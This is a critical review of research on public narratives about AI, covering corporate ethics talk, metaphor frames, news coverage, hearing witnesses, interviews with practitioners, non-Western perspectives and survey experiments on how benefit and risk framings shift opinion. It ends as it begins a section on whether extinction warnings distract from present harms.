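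The growth of safety talk is harder to judge than the gap between safety and ethics, because the yearly figures are totals, and a company that publishes more will use most words more often. A company can also discuss ethics without naming it, for instance in an article about bias. Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engages in ethics-washing, which means using talk of ethics to protect a reputation. But a company that hardly mentions ethics can't be using that word to protect its reputation. It could be using "safety" that way, but showing this would require comparing what OpenAI says with what it does, which the researchers leave to future work. They also say that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety, but its website had no mentions of ethics before 2019, so there was little discussion of ethics to absorb.

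All three researchers work in information science or computing at the University of Illinois, and they draw on literature that is already critical of corporate ethics. They have published their code, so sceptics can check the counts. The larger limitation is that they studied only one company's website, which is not enough to show that a narrative is dominant.

### When the same words hide a disagreement

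*Talking Past Each Other?* compares what the European Commission, Google and Microsoft published about ethical AI between 2017 and June 2023. Evers, an independent researcher who had no funding for the study, asked first whether the three used the same words and then whether they meant the same things by them.

The Commission and the two companies largely agreed at first. All three endorsed fairness, accountability, privacy and safety, and treated unfairness mainly as bias that engineers could remove. Their differences were easy to miss. The Commission's guidelines briefly included price-fixing among the sources of unfairness, while Google recommended early fairness checks partly because fixing problems later wastes engineers' time. The Commission also saw voluntary principles as a step towards law, whereas the companies thought such principles were enough.

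The disagreement became open after the Commission announced in 2020 that it wanted binding rules and proposed the AI Act in 2021. The proposal would have given regulators full access to the data behind high-risk systems and, in some cases, to the source code. Google and Microsoft both objected, citing security, privacy and trade secrets. The proposal also required datasets to be "free of errors and complete". Google said this was not technically feasible, and Microsoft argued that good data alone could never guarantee fairness.

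Evers concludes that the prospect of law pushed the companies to reveal that they wanted more control over how to comply. That is probably true, but it doesn't make their objections wrong. Large datasets contain errors that nobody can detect, and the final Act asks for error-free data only "to the best extent possible". The types of document studied could also explain the timing. Most of the earlier ones are guidelines, statements of principle and blog posts, while the key later ones are replies to public consultations, where officials ask companies what they dislike. Evers admits that the study can't prove the proposal caused the change, and that the one person who chose the passages may have done so selectively. Even so, a researcher who only counted uses of "fairness" in the early documents would have found agreement and missed the coming dispute.

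### Racing, travelling, fighting and building

Stone's *International AI Narratives Research* (2024), written for a project with Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, looks at metaphors instead of single words. It draws on a sample of 300,000 words from the EU, the UK and the US, much of it from committee hearings. The speakers include political leaders, legislators, civil servants, companies, academics and advocates, and Stone added social media comments from the public. Stone sorted the material using a list of 22 "narrative frames" and found that four dominate.

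| Frame | Who favours it | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Journey-race | Industry | The prize is worth having, the race has begun, and rules exist to keep it fair |
| Journey | Civil servants, and many politicians | Progress is being made, though nobody says where it leads |
| War | Advocates, academics, politicians and the public | Shared values are under attack, so everyone must unite against an enemy |
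| Building | Political leaders, and some advocates and academics | People make something useful together, and haste weakens it |

Stone calls these metaphors frames, but they are small narratives, since a race has competitors, a prize and a lesson about what to do. Stone's examples include Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who told US senators that testing should happen at "regular checkpoints" as companies race to be first. In Stone's view, someone who talks this way leaves no room to ask whether anybody should be racing. But a metaphor's effect depends a good deal on the argument around it. Amodei used this one to argue for tests, and people who want to slow AI down also complain about a race.

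Stone argues that advocates for safer AI accidentally help the industry. When they talk of war, the public looks for an enemy. Most people distrust technology companies but don't consider them evil enough, and software isn't a person, so they settle on a foreign state such as China. They then want their own country's companies to win the race. Each step is plausible, but Stone tests none of them. Stone cites a Stanford experiment in which people who read about crime as a beast were more inclined to favour policing than people who read about it as a virus. This is evidence that a metaphor can change answers about crime, but it doesn't show that advocates' talk of war turns the public against China or increases support for Silicon Valley.

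The talk also gives no counts for the four frames and no indication of whether a second person would have sorted the passages the same way. An even split across seven kinds of speaker in three places would leave about 14,000 words for each combination, or roughly an hour and a half of speech. Stone infers from the industry's consistency that its speakers choose their metaphors deliberately. They may, but people who attend the same meetings also end up talking alike. The web page that presents the findings invites people working on AI policy to get in touch about their messaging, so Stone, as someone who advises on framing, has a reason to believe that poor framing is why advocates lose.

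### What the news teaches, and who gets to speak

In 2018 the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, at the University of Oxford, reported that industry was leading the UK debate. Nearly 60% of the articles about AI in its sample were about companies' products, announcements or other initiatives. The researchers collected those articles years before ChatGPT made AI daily news, so the finding describes an earlier period of coverage.

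In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) studied the lessons that news articles about AI convey. They gathered 48,201 articles that mention AI, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 English-language news organizations in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They kept the 8,924 that mention AI more than in passing and drew 4,000 of the rest for comparison. They then asked two language models to state the moral of each article and reduce it to a few keywords. Human readers checked the keywords for a sample of 100 articles and rated 96% of one model's and 82% of the other's at least moderately relevant.

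North American articles about AI tend to have morals about scepticism, risk, exploitation, greed and bias, while those from the other regions more often have morals about progress, prosperity and cooperation. But North American articles are more often negative when they aren't about AI, which suggests that the region's journalists aren't unusually worried about it. The estimated chance that a North American article is negative is 33.1% if it is about AI and 40.8% if it isn't. In the other three regions, the chance for AI articles is between 12.8% and 14.7%.

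Piper and Pearman also compared how often articles contain a cautionary lesson. Such lessons were 15.1 percentage points more common in North America than in the other regions, but only 5.0 points more common after the researchers adjusted for how negative each article was. Warning about AI makes an article more negative, so this adjustment may also remove some of the caution they set out to measure. The comparison with articles on other subjects doesn't have this problem and is the better evidence for a general habit of gloomy reporting.

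The two researchers, who work on language and literature at McGill University, relied on models made by OpenAI and Google, both part of the industry that the articles cover. They did not record whom journalists quoted, so their results can't show whether companies still lead the debate. Coverage can be both cautious and industry-led, as when a newspaper reports a chief executive's warning that his own product could be dangerous.

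Witness lists show more directly who gets heard. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Leach reports that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used their accounts of AI to make some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. The degree of imbalance depends on who counts as industry. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two academic computer scientists who warn about losing control of AI, testified beside Amodei at the second hearing, and the last hearing was devoted to insiders' perspectives. Leach is also a committed critic, who introduces AI through Emily Bender's view that it is a marketing term, but readers who disagree can still use the list of witnesses.

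### Why supply is not persuasion

Counts like these measure the supply of stories, and they treat an article with ten readers like one with a million. Even with audience figures, a researcher could not tell whether the stories had persuaded anyone. If alarming articles and public worry both rise in the months after a company releases a powerful chatbot, the articles may have frightened people, editors may have responded to fear that already existed, or journalists and the public may have reacted separately to the chatbot. The newspapers would look identical in all three cases, so reading them would not show which explanation is true. Counting the frames in millions of tweets by members of Congress has the same problem. An organization with money can also increase the supply of a story by paying people to spread it.

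In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the longest-standing advocates of slowing AI down, had been critical in the decision to start the company. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) use this case to suggest how a warning can backfire. As people pass on the message "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation", they drop the call for regulation, and the remaining prediction excites investors. Altman's recollection is a single case and may have been teasing, so it can't show how often this happens. But it is a personal account of what influenced an actual decision, which a word count can't provide.

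### Asking people who build AI

To combine the breadth of a text study with the detail of conversation, Anthis and colleagues built topic models and interviewed AI professionals. The models drew on 371,312 newspaper articles and 1,391,195 tweets by verified accounts, the earliest from 2018. The researchers conducted 30 interviews in 2021 and 27 in 2023, with 13 people taking part twice. The interviewer used topics from early versions of the models as prompts, and the answers helped the researchers interpret the texts.

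Interpreting a topic model depends heavily on the person who names the topics. In the news articles, one topic's nearest words are "discrimination", "racial", "stereotypes", "unconscious" and "racism", and the label "Bias" is hard to dispute. The researchers labelled a Twitter topic "Existentialism", but its nearest words are "answering", "answer", "answers", "answered" and "scarier", which could fit almost any subject.

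They organize their findings into three debates. The first is about method, and whether builders should put human expertise into a system or let abilities emerge from data and computing power. The second is about mind, and whether AI is a tool or something closer to a coworker. The third is about morality, and mainly whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. These debates cut across the four narratives that Gilardi's group identified. For example, an accelerationist and someone who fears extinction may both expect surprising abilities to emerge from larger systems and disagree only about whether to build them.

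When asked who is responsible for harm done by AI, interview participants most often pointed to the data. One said he had sat on the AI ethics committee of a large international organization, and that the committee broke up without agreeing on any standard. He said other members were frustrated that they couldn't treat the AI itself as a moral agent. A developer named Manish rejected such excuses and said his colleagues could not close their eyes and blame bad data. On moral questions, participants tended to stress either benefits or risks and seldom both, so apparently few of them told the balancing narrative.

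The interviewer found the interviewees through LinkedIn events. About half lived in the United States, and three-quarters were men. He coded all the interviews himself. Anthis has published repeatedly on how people perceive minds in machines, which may partly explain why mind became one of the three debates. The researchers say their methods don't support strong claims about causes.

### Asking experts which stories are missing

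In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) asked directly which stories about AI are missing. They interviewed 25 scholars from fields including computing, literature, education and AI ethics in the summer of 2020. The scholars described public stories about AI as extreme. Hopeful stories present AI as a cure for every problem or a kind of magic, and fearful ones show machines overtaking humanity or taking people's jobs. The scholars blamed the news media, science fiction writers and, above all, large technology companies for these extremes.

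Participants felt that stories about ordinary uses of AI were missing, such as helping to sort post, run farms and manage supply chains. One called these "boring stories" that nevertheless explain how civilization works. More than half wanted to hear about AI in art and creativity, and others mentioned healthcare, climate, community, social justice and spiritual growth. A participant with very poor eyesight was eagerly waiting for self-driving cars, while their partner hated the idea. A neglected story may therefore be a hopeful one, and disabled people may want a technology that others are free to distrust because they need it less.

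Chubb and colleagues state that they studied what experts believe about narratives rather than the narratives themselves. Their questions also encouraged scholars to name gaps, since a scholar asked what is missing will usually think of something. The preference for art may partly reflect the researchers' backgrounds, as two belonged to a digital creativity laboratory and one to a department of theatre, film and television. This preference was also not a good guide to what artists would say. By the time Anthis and colleagues had finished collecting news, their topics included one about striking Hollywood writers and actors.

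Most of these experts also dismissed superintelligence as science fiction. One said that no AI system could do anything like what most humans can do, a remark that is out of date in 2026. The experts believed that talk of superintelligence draws attention away from more pressing problems, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis, but this was an impression and they had no measurements of attention to support it. They could be right that the public hears a narrow range of stories but wrong about which of those stories deserve to be taken seriously.

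### A decade of British controversies

A project at the University of Warwick brought experts together to judge the quality of whole disputes. Shaping AI's *Shifting AI controversies* (2023) describes a workshop in London in March 2023, at which about 35 people from science, government, industry, activism and the arts reviewed five controversies from the previous decade:

- whether COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for US courts, is racially biased;
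- a deal that gave the Google company DeepMind access to data from the National Health Service (NHS);
- a study that used AI to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs;
- a paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots";
- the long argument over whether machine learning can produce general intelligence.

The project team had already analysed who argued about each of the five cases on Twitter. Activists and people from the technology industry were especially prominent, and academics had a notable presence. Policymakers, doctors and lawyers were prominent only in the NHS case. The workshop participants thought this case had also given patients a way into the wider question of NHS contracts with technology companies. They judged the COMPAS debate much more harshly, seeing it as dominated by experts and as having a white, middle-class bias. In all five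 cases they saw the same underlying worry that a few companies control the infrastructure everyone else depends on.

Shaping AI contrasts this history with the spring of 2023, when, in its account, a narrow set of industry voices such as Elon Musk's took over. The history is valuable because it shows that people were raising many of the problems of generative AI years before ChatGPT. The contrast is less well supported, because the workshop didn't measure the debate of 2023, and the pause letter that Shaping AI attributes to Musk and other industry figures came from the Future of Life Institute. The finding that experts dominate is also partly a result of the team asking experts to suggest controversies and keeping those with the most research behind them. A dispute among delivery drivers over an app that cut their pay would probably not have qualified.

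Britain's Economic and Social Research Council funded the project. Its organizers favour wider public participation, and they asked their guests to make plasticine models of the controversies society needs. One recommendation is to consult the public in the middle of a dispute, after it has stopped being a specialist matter but before the sides' positions have become fixed.

### What people outside the dominant institutions would tell instead

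The people in most of these studies live in rich countries. Brown and colleagues searched for qualitative research on what AI practitioners think about AI's effects, and kept 27 papers from 386 results. Twelve didn't discuss who the participants were, 11 covered North America, Europe, Australia or Taiwan, two covered the Asia-Pacific region and two were mixed. A further search for the views of researchers in underrepresented countries produced four more papers. Both searches were limited to work in English, so they probably missed some studies that a policymaker who reads only English would also miss.

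The few studies that exist record different narratives. Sixteen people interviewed in Cambodia and Senegal named foreign consultants and governments among the main actors in their countries' AI, and those in Senegal complained that private companies held the data they needed. The interviewees were more concerned with who controls the technology than with rogue machines or biased programs. In India, a study based on 36 interviews found that Western ideas of algorithmic fairness rest on American law and leave out other traditions, such as restorative justice, which aims to repair a harm. Contributors to a report on Asia and the Pacific wanted communities to share data and governments to manage risks without trying to avoid them all. Several African scholars want developers to judge AI by what it does for local livelihoods, whereas rich countries tend to look at profit and new markets.

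One of the data scientists Anthis and colleagues interviewed, whom they call Deepak, told a story from Indian history. Britain bought cheap Indian cotton, processed it in Britain and sold the cloth back to India, and the Indian textile industry collapsed within decades. Deepak fears that a few companies and countries could use AI in the same way, but with the power to manipulate people as well as economies. His comparison shows that a technology can work as intended and still ruin those who don't own it, a danger that a forecast about superintelligence omits. By itself, the comparison proves nothing about AI. Deepak acknowledges that small Indian firms also use ChatGPT, and economists would need data to tell whether those firms gain or lose from it.

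Some Indigenous writers question the roles AI is given in these stories. In *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how people might include AI in their circle of relationships, as they do other non-human kin. Describing AI as something between a tool and a coworker leaves out this possibility. Feminist writers have tended to ask about work and power. In *Data Feminism* (2020), Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein want the people who build data systems to show the labour of everyone involved, which would bring badly paid data workers into stories that usually focus on founders and machines.

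These accounts need the same scrutiny as any company's. Most come from academics and professionals, who may not speak for farmers in Senegal or data workers in Nairobi. Some contain claims that other people can check, such as who holds Senegal's data, while others are harder to test. Brown and colleagues also describe what they call resistance narratives, such as Dan McQuillan's argument that AI is likely to increase authoritarianism and austerity. They acknowledge that this work is not empirical in the way the interview studies are.

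Funding also complicates the alternatives. The African Masters of Machine Intelligence, a degree programme that trains AI researchers, has partnered with Google and Facebook. According to Brown and colleagues, its founders and leading academics have said they want Africans to direct research towards problems Africans consider important. They could not easily have trained researchers without the companies' support, but the large salaries such companies offer are one reason promising researchers leave.

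## Survey experiments: what benefit and risk stories do to opinion and action

Counting stories about AI shows only what the public could have heard, so researchers use survey experiments to find out what people make of them. They randomly assign respondents to read different messages, so if the groups' answers differ by more than chance would usually produce, the messages are probably the reason. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A control group that reads no message provides the baseline.

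### When people hear two frames at once

For many years, respondents in framing experiments mostly heard one side. People who read that a hate group's rally was a matter of free speech were more willing to allow it than people who read that it threatened public safety. Results like this made public opinion look easy to manipulate. In 2004 the political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault pointed out that people in a real dispute hear both sides. When they gave some respondents opposing frames on the same issue, those respondents tended to choose the position that fitted their existing political values. If this is typical, competition between frames protects people from manipulation, but it also leaves most of them with the positions they were already inclined to hold.

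In 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman asked what happens when one frame is more convincing than the other. They had separate groups of people rate the frames beforehand to identify which were strong and which were weak. Two strong frames on opposite sides tended to cancel each other out. A strong frame beat a weak one, and repeating the weak one didn't help it. "Strong" meant only that an audience finds the frame convincing, possibly because it appeals to fear or prejudice.

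None of these outcomes guarantees a better debate. If one frame is accurate and the other misleading, people who hear both and end up in the middle are worse informed than people who heard only the accurate one. And people can fall back on their values only if they know which side those values favour. Most people have some idea where they stand on free speech, but it is much less obvious whether someone who values equality should want more or less AI in hospitals.

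### One sentence and a picture of the Terminator

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues tested competing frames about AI on 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Everyone read a short definition of AI. One group also read that some people say AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems (the "social progress" frame). Another read that AI brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity" (the "Pandora's box" frame). A third group read both sentences in random order, and the control group read neither.

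The researchers also varied the pictures respondents saw. Some saw none, and others saw Amazon's and Apple's voice assistants, two friendly-looking robots, or menacing AIs from the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films. Respondents then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support).

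The average score was 2.59 after the progress frame, 2.41 after Pandora's box, 2.55 after both and 2.50 after neither. Only the gap between the progress and Pandora's box groups was significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the one who had read about progress would be the more favourable about 55 times in 100, compared with 50 if the frames made no difference.

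We can't tell from the group that read both sentences whether competing frames cancel out. Its average lies between those of the two one-sided groups, as it would if the frames cancelled out, but it doesn't differ significantly from either. Neither one-sided group differed measurably from the control group, so there was little effect to cancel.

Pictures made no significant difference by themselves, but they did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw the voice assistants, and lowest (2.22) among those who read about danger and saw the film villains. That gap of about half a point is more than twice the gap between the two texts. But these are the two most extreme of 16 combinations, each with only about 120 people, so the gap probably overstates what a well-chosen picture adds.

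Brewer later returned to competing messages in *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 1,035 Americans about programs that generate images. Some respondents saw tweets that treated the results as real art, some saw tweets about artists' concerns or outrage, and some saw competing interpretations. Following technology news and watching science fiction both predicted support. These are correlations, since the researchers didn't assign people their news and viewing habits, and people who already like technology may seek out both.

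### Reading about a chatbot and talking to one

A single sentence is a weak test of how stories affect opinion. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 people in Germany a short news-style article about a study in which a chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions stressed progress, and the others stressed harm, uncertainty and the question of who is accountable. The versions also differed in whether they described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, precise and objective, or neither. Readers then rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale.

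The researchers report that the progress version increased trust by 0.43 points, but this figure applies only to readers whose article described the chatbot as neither human-like nor machine-like, because the statistical model includes interactions between the frame and the description. Adding the interaction terms gives a difference of 0.03 points for readers of the human-like description and −0.05 for readers of the machine-like one. The average across all three groups is about 0.14, and the frame made a clear difference to only a third of the sample.

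By the same calculation, the machine-like description raised trust by 0.48 points among people who had read about risks and not at all among people who had read about progress. Silva Luna and colleagues tentatively suggest that this is because worried readers welcome some reassurance, while hopeful readers don't need it.

In a second experiment, 868 people read a hopeful or worrying article about AI and labour shortages, then questioned a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The article did not reliably change how they judged the chatbot. Giving the chatbot a human name, a face and a warm manner made people feel more connected to it, by 0.54 points, but did not make them trust it more overall.

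The researchers did find that the hopeful article reduced fear, and that less fearful people trusted the chatbot more. This indirect effect amounted to only 0.05 points of trust. It is also less certain than the other results, because the researchers assigned the articles at random but could not do the same with fear. People who frighten easily may distrust chatbots for other reasons.

Some people also answered these online surveys carelessly. The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions. That would have removed about three-quarters of the participants in each experiment, so they raised the limit to five blocks before analysing any data. Careless answers add noise, which makes small effects harder to detect.

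### Does the wording matter, or the story?

Some critics object to the language of AI stories as much as to their plots. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that describing AI as an agent hides the people who build it. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about language models or recommendation systems. Some participants read that nobody fully understands how the models "think", while others read an edited version in which nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them".

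Participants answered questions before and after reading. In one set, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, which let the researchers test whether human-like wording shifts blame away from companies. Other questions covered loss of control, the replacement of workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well "no effect" and "some effect" predict the data. Their results are therefore evidence that the effect is negligible, which is a stronger finding than failing to detect one.

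Of the 815 people in the analysis, 97 instead read a set of articles warning of catastrophe, including a prediction that AI may soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers included this group to check whether a single reading session could change views at all. They chose warnings because earlier work by Palm and colleagues (2025) suggested that risk framing can affect how people see AI. The group's views shifted substantially, and its members also described a chatbot in more human terms afterwards.

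A survey like this can therefore detect a change of opinion when there is one. In one sitting, a story about catastrophe evidently changes opinion more than a choice of verbs does. But the researchers used unedited articles from other sources as the alarming material, so nobody can tell whether the vivid language, the new information or the people quoted caused the change. Critics of human-like wording can also reply that they worry about years of exposure, whereas participants took 38 minutes on average to complete the whole task.

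### What facts about energy change

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) surveyed 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8% by 2050, or by 40% in combination with other policies and clean electricity. Others read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Each message cited either a scientific source or a news article, and a control group read no message.

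These messages changed beliefs more than anything in the German experiments. Respondents rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the control group averaged 8.5. The favourable message raised the rating by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4, leaving the two groups about 50 points apart. Part of this shift is presumably learning, since many people had probably never seen the figures before. Citing a scientist instead of a journalist made almost no difference.

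Opinions about policy moved much less. On a similar scale, support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies rose by 5.4 points after the unfavourable message and fell by 4.2 after the favourable one. The researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. This was legitimate because they had registered their predictions in advance, but the rise would narrowly miss the 5% significance threshold in an ordinary two-sided test. The fall misses that threshold even in the one-sided test, although the paper's abstract reports the fall as a finding.

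The favourable message had a larger effect on support for subsidizing AI-controlled heating and cooling, raising it by 15.4 points. It explained how AI saves energy in buildings, so the subsidy question matched it almost exactly. The unfavourable message was about chatbots and search engines. Its readers said they would use chatbots less and became more pessimistic about what AI will do to humanity. Readers of the favourable message changed on neither point, but they became keener on AI-enabled thermostats. Because the messages had different subjects, these results can't show whether hope or fear is more persuasive, but they do suggest that people apply a message mainly to its subject.

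Readers of all four versions also felt less informed about AI and the environment than the control group did, by roughly four to five points. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that respondents had not previously considered AI's energy use and its energy savings together. This could be good for debate, since people who realize that an issue is more complicated than they thought have a reason to keep listening, but the researchers didn't test whether respondents did so.

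### Three speeches about jobs

The largest of these experiments tested short stories with a plot and a moral, and gave people a chance to act on them. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy between 10 October and 4 November 2024. They wanted to know why political parties say so little about AI and automation when so many voters are worried.

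Many people were worried about AI, but fewer knew how it works. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% wanted politicians to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition. When the researchers asked how systems like ChatGPT work and offered three answers, only 24% chose the correct one, that they make predictions from patterns, compared with the third expected from random guessing.

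Everyone outside the control group read one of three speeches by an invented politician, all of which begin and end with the same words. The optimistic speaker predicts higher productivity and new jobs, and vows that "misplaced fears" will not stop technology. The pessimistic speaker predicts fewer jobs, lower wages and gains that go mainly to "tech tycoons", and promises to protect workers. The balanced speaker calls the future uncertain, repeats both sets of predictions and promises both to promote AI and to protect workers. None of the speeches mentions extinction, a narrative that Hoes and Gilardi tested separately.

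Respondents had to correctly answer questions about the speech they were given before they could continue. They then said whether politicians should intervene, wrote two arguments for their answer and picked the policies they liked. Finally, they could choose one of three petitions that matched the speeches, or none.

| Change from the control group, in percentage points | Optimistic speech | Balanced speech | Pessimistic speech |
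|---|---|---|---|
| Wants politicians to intervene | −2.6* | +4.0* | +6.7* |
| Mentions job losses | −2.9* | +5.5* | +12.1* |
| Gives a pro-market argument | +8.3* | +2.9* | no clear change |
| Would sign any petition | −3.0* | −3.5* | +0.8 |
| Would sign the optimistic petition | −1.3 | −3.4* | −0.9 |
| Would sign the balanced petition | +0.6 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Would sign the pessimistic petition | −2.3* | −1.4 | +0.9 |

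*\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.*

The balanced speech comes closest here to presenting two frames at once. If its hopeful and fearful halves had had equal influence, demand for intervention would have been midway between the results for the other two speeches, about 2 points above the control group. It was 4 points above, so the warning may have been the stronger frame. But the difference between 2 and 4 points is small enough to be chance, and the speaker also promised "thoughtful interventions", which may have made intervening sound reasonable. Hearing one politician reconcile two positions also differs from hearing two politicians contradict each other.

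The speeches affected people's reasons more than their verdicts. After the pessimistic speech, many more respondents mentioned job losses, and after the optimistic one, many more defended markets. Only the balanced speech clearly increased both responses. This slightly supports the balancing narrative, since its readers had more than one consideration in mind, but respondents may have just repeated what they had read.

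The optimistic speech reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic beforehand, and the other two speeches raised concern about jobs mostly among optimists. Sniderman and Theriault's results might suggest that respondents would retreat to the views they already held, but these respondents did not. This looks like the open-mindedness that Mill hoped for, though it is partly because a speaker can't persuade people to start worrying about jobs if they already do.

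Support rose less for particular policies than for the general idea of intervening. Battiston and colleagues conclude that the speeches did not increase demand for redistribution or for regulating big technology companies, although their results show small increases in both after all three speeches. Even the optimistic speech had this effect, so reading about the subject and answering questions on it may have led people to tick more boxes whatever the speaker said.

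### Does politicizing AI reduce mobilization?

Willingness to sign the petition fell by about 3 points after the optimistic and balanced speeches, but not after the pessimistic one. The balanced and pessimistic groups ended up 4.3 points apart, about three times the difference that chance would typically produce between groups of this size. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential". The pessimistic speech was no less political than the others, so if politicizing AI put people off signing, that speech should have done so too.

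Reassurance may be a better explanation. People who have just heard that AI will create jobs, or that a thoughtful politician will look after both sides, have less reason to sign anything. The optimistic speech reduced support for the pessimistic petition without increasing support for the optimistic one. In a later survey, respondents expected few people to sign the optimistic petition, including those who had chosen it themselves, so optimists may have thought signing was pointless. Tedium is another possibility, because the control group had no speech to read and no questions to pass, but the pessimistic group did the same extra work and stayed as willing to sign as the control group.

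The speeches also probably did not politicize AI. An issue usually becomes political when parties take opposing positions and voters learn which one their party holds. Here each respondent read a speech by a single speaker who had no party or opponent, and 84% said afterwards that the survey did not seem politically oriented. The experiment could not reproduce two possible effects of a real campaign, which might put people off by making the subject unpleasant or draw them in by giving them a side to support.

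The estimates also vary by country, though the researchers found no significant difference between countries. In the United States, willingness to sign fell by 5.1 points after either the optimistic or the balanced speech. In Germany and Italy it fell by between 1.4 and 3.0 points. None of those falls was significant, but effects that small are hard to detect in a third of the sample. The fall may well be general, but only the American results establish it. Among people over 65, the pessimistic speech increased willingness to sign by 6.7 points. That is one result from a dozen subgroups and should be tested again before anyone relies on it.

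Battiston and colleagues use their findings to explain why politicians avoid the subject, but the findings are more encouraging than that explanation suggests for a politician who wants to warn about job losses. The pessimistic speech increased demand for intervention more than either of the other speeches did, and it did not measurably reduce willingness to sign a petition. A politician with an optimistic message has more reason to avoid the subject, because the optimistic speech drew no additional signatures for the optimistic petition.

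The researchers also say that the speeches reduced polarization. Their index of polarization is four times the product of the share of people who chose the optimistic petition and the share who chose the pessimistic one. It is 1 when each camp has half the signers and 0 when either camp is empty. The index fell after the optimistic and balanced speeches and rose slightly after the pessimistic one. But it would also fall if nearly everyone became a pessimist, and it doesn't measure whether the two camps understand each other better. The Deliberative Reason Index, which compares people's reasons with their preferred policies, comes closer to measuring that.

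In December 2024 and January 2025 the researchers surveyed 2,991 of the respondents again. The groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any particular policy. If the groups were of similar size, the follow-up would probably have detected a lasting effect of 6.7 points but could easily have missed one of 2.6 points. In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had collapsed, so the stories had to compete with other news for respondents' attention, as they would in ordinary political life.

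### One message, a questionnaire and no debate

Most of these experiments involve a single sitting, which makes it hard to measure the effect of dominant narratives. By definition, nearly everyone has already heard a dominant story, including the control group. By late 2024, respondents had lived through two years of news about ChatGPT and decades of films about killer machines. Showing them another warning measures only the effect of that additional warning. The effect of all the earlier ones could be much larger, but researchers can't recruit a control group that hasn't been exposed to them.

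In another respect, the experiments probably exaggerate the effect of these stories, because newspaper readers can skip an article or stop after the headline. Hou's team excluded people who failed a reading test, and Battiston's team made respondents answer questions about the speech until they got them right.

Answering a questionnaire also takes little effort. About 43% of Battiston's respondents said they would sign a petition, but only around 3% of the sample signed when given a link at the end of the survey. Some of that drop is due to the design, because the survey company did not allow the link to appear next to the question. The researchers could not trace the 320 signatures back to the speeches, so they can't say whether any speech changed what people did. Of those who signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. The signers were self-selected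 and too few to support the researchers' projection of 6.8 million signatures if the entire American population behaved the same way.

The largest omission in these experiments is debate itself. Respondents read and answered alone, and never had to reply to an objection or explain themselves to someone who disagreed. Battiston's team came closest to measuring the quality of reasons when they collected written arguments, but they had a language model sort them by theme rather than quality. One of the examples they gave the model, "Bc it's going to take everyone job", counts as an argument about labour, as would a careful paragraph about retraining. The quoted example would probably score only 1 out of 3 for justification on the Discourse Quality Index.

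Researchers could close this gap with existing methods. They could score the written arguments for justification, or bring together people who had heard rival stories and apply the Deliberative Reason Index before and after they talked. Campaign researchers already combine experiments with group discussion to find effective messages, as in the tests on 8,255 Americans behind FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). An experiment on debate would need a different measure of success, because people can reason better after hearing both stories without changing their minds.

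## Do stories about extinction draw concern away from present harms?

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A few weeks earlier, hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, quotes the editors comparing such warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and arguing that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editors were stating the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern or resources away from present harms.

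In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender argue that AI companies publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". One of their examples is a meeting with President Joe Biden in the summer of 2023, when executives made voluntary promises that Hanna and Bender call toothless. They say software already on the market was meanwhile contributing to wrongful arrests, wage theft and housing discrimination.

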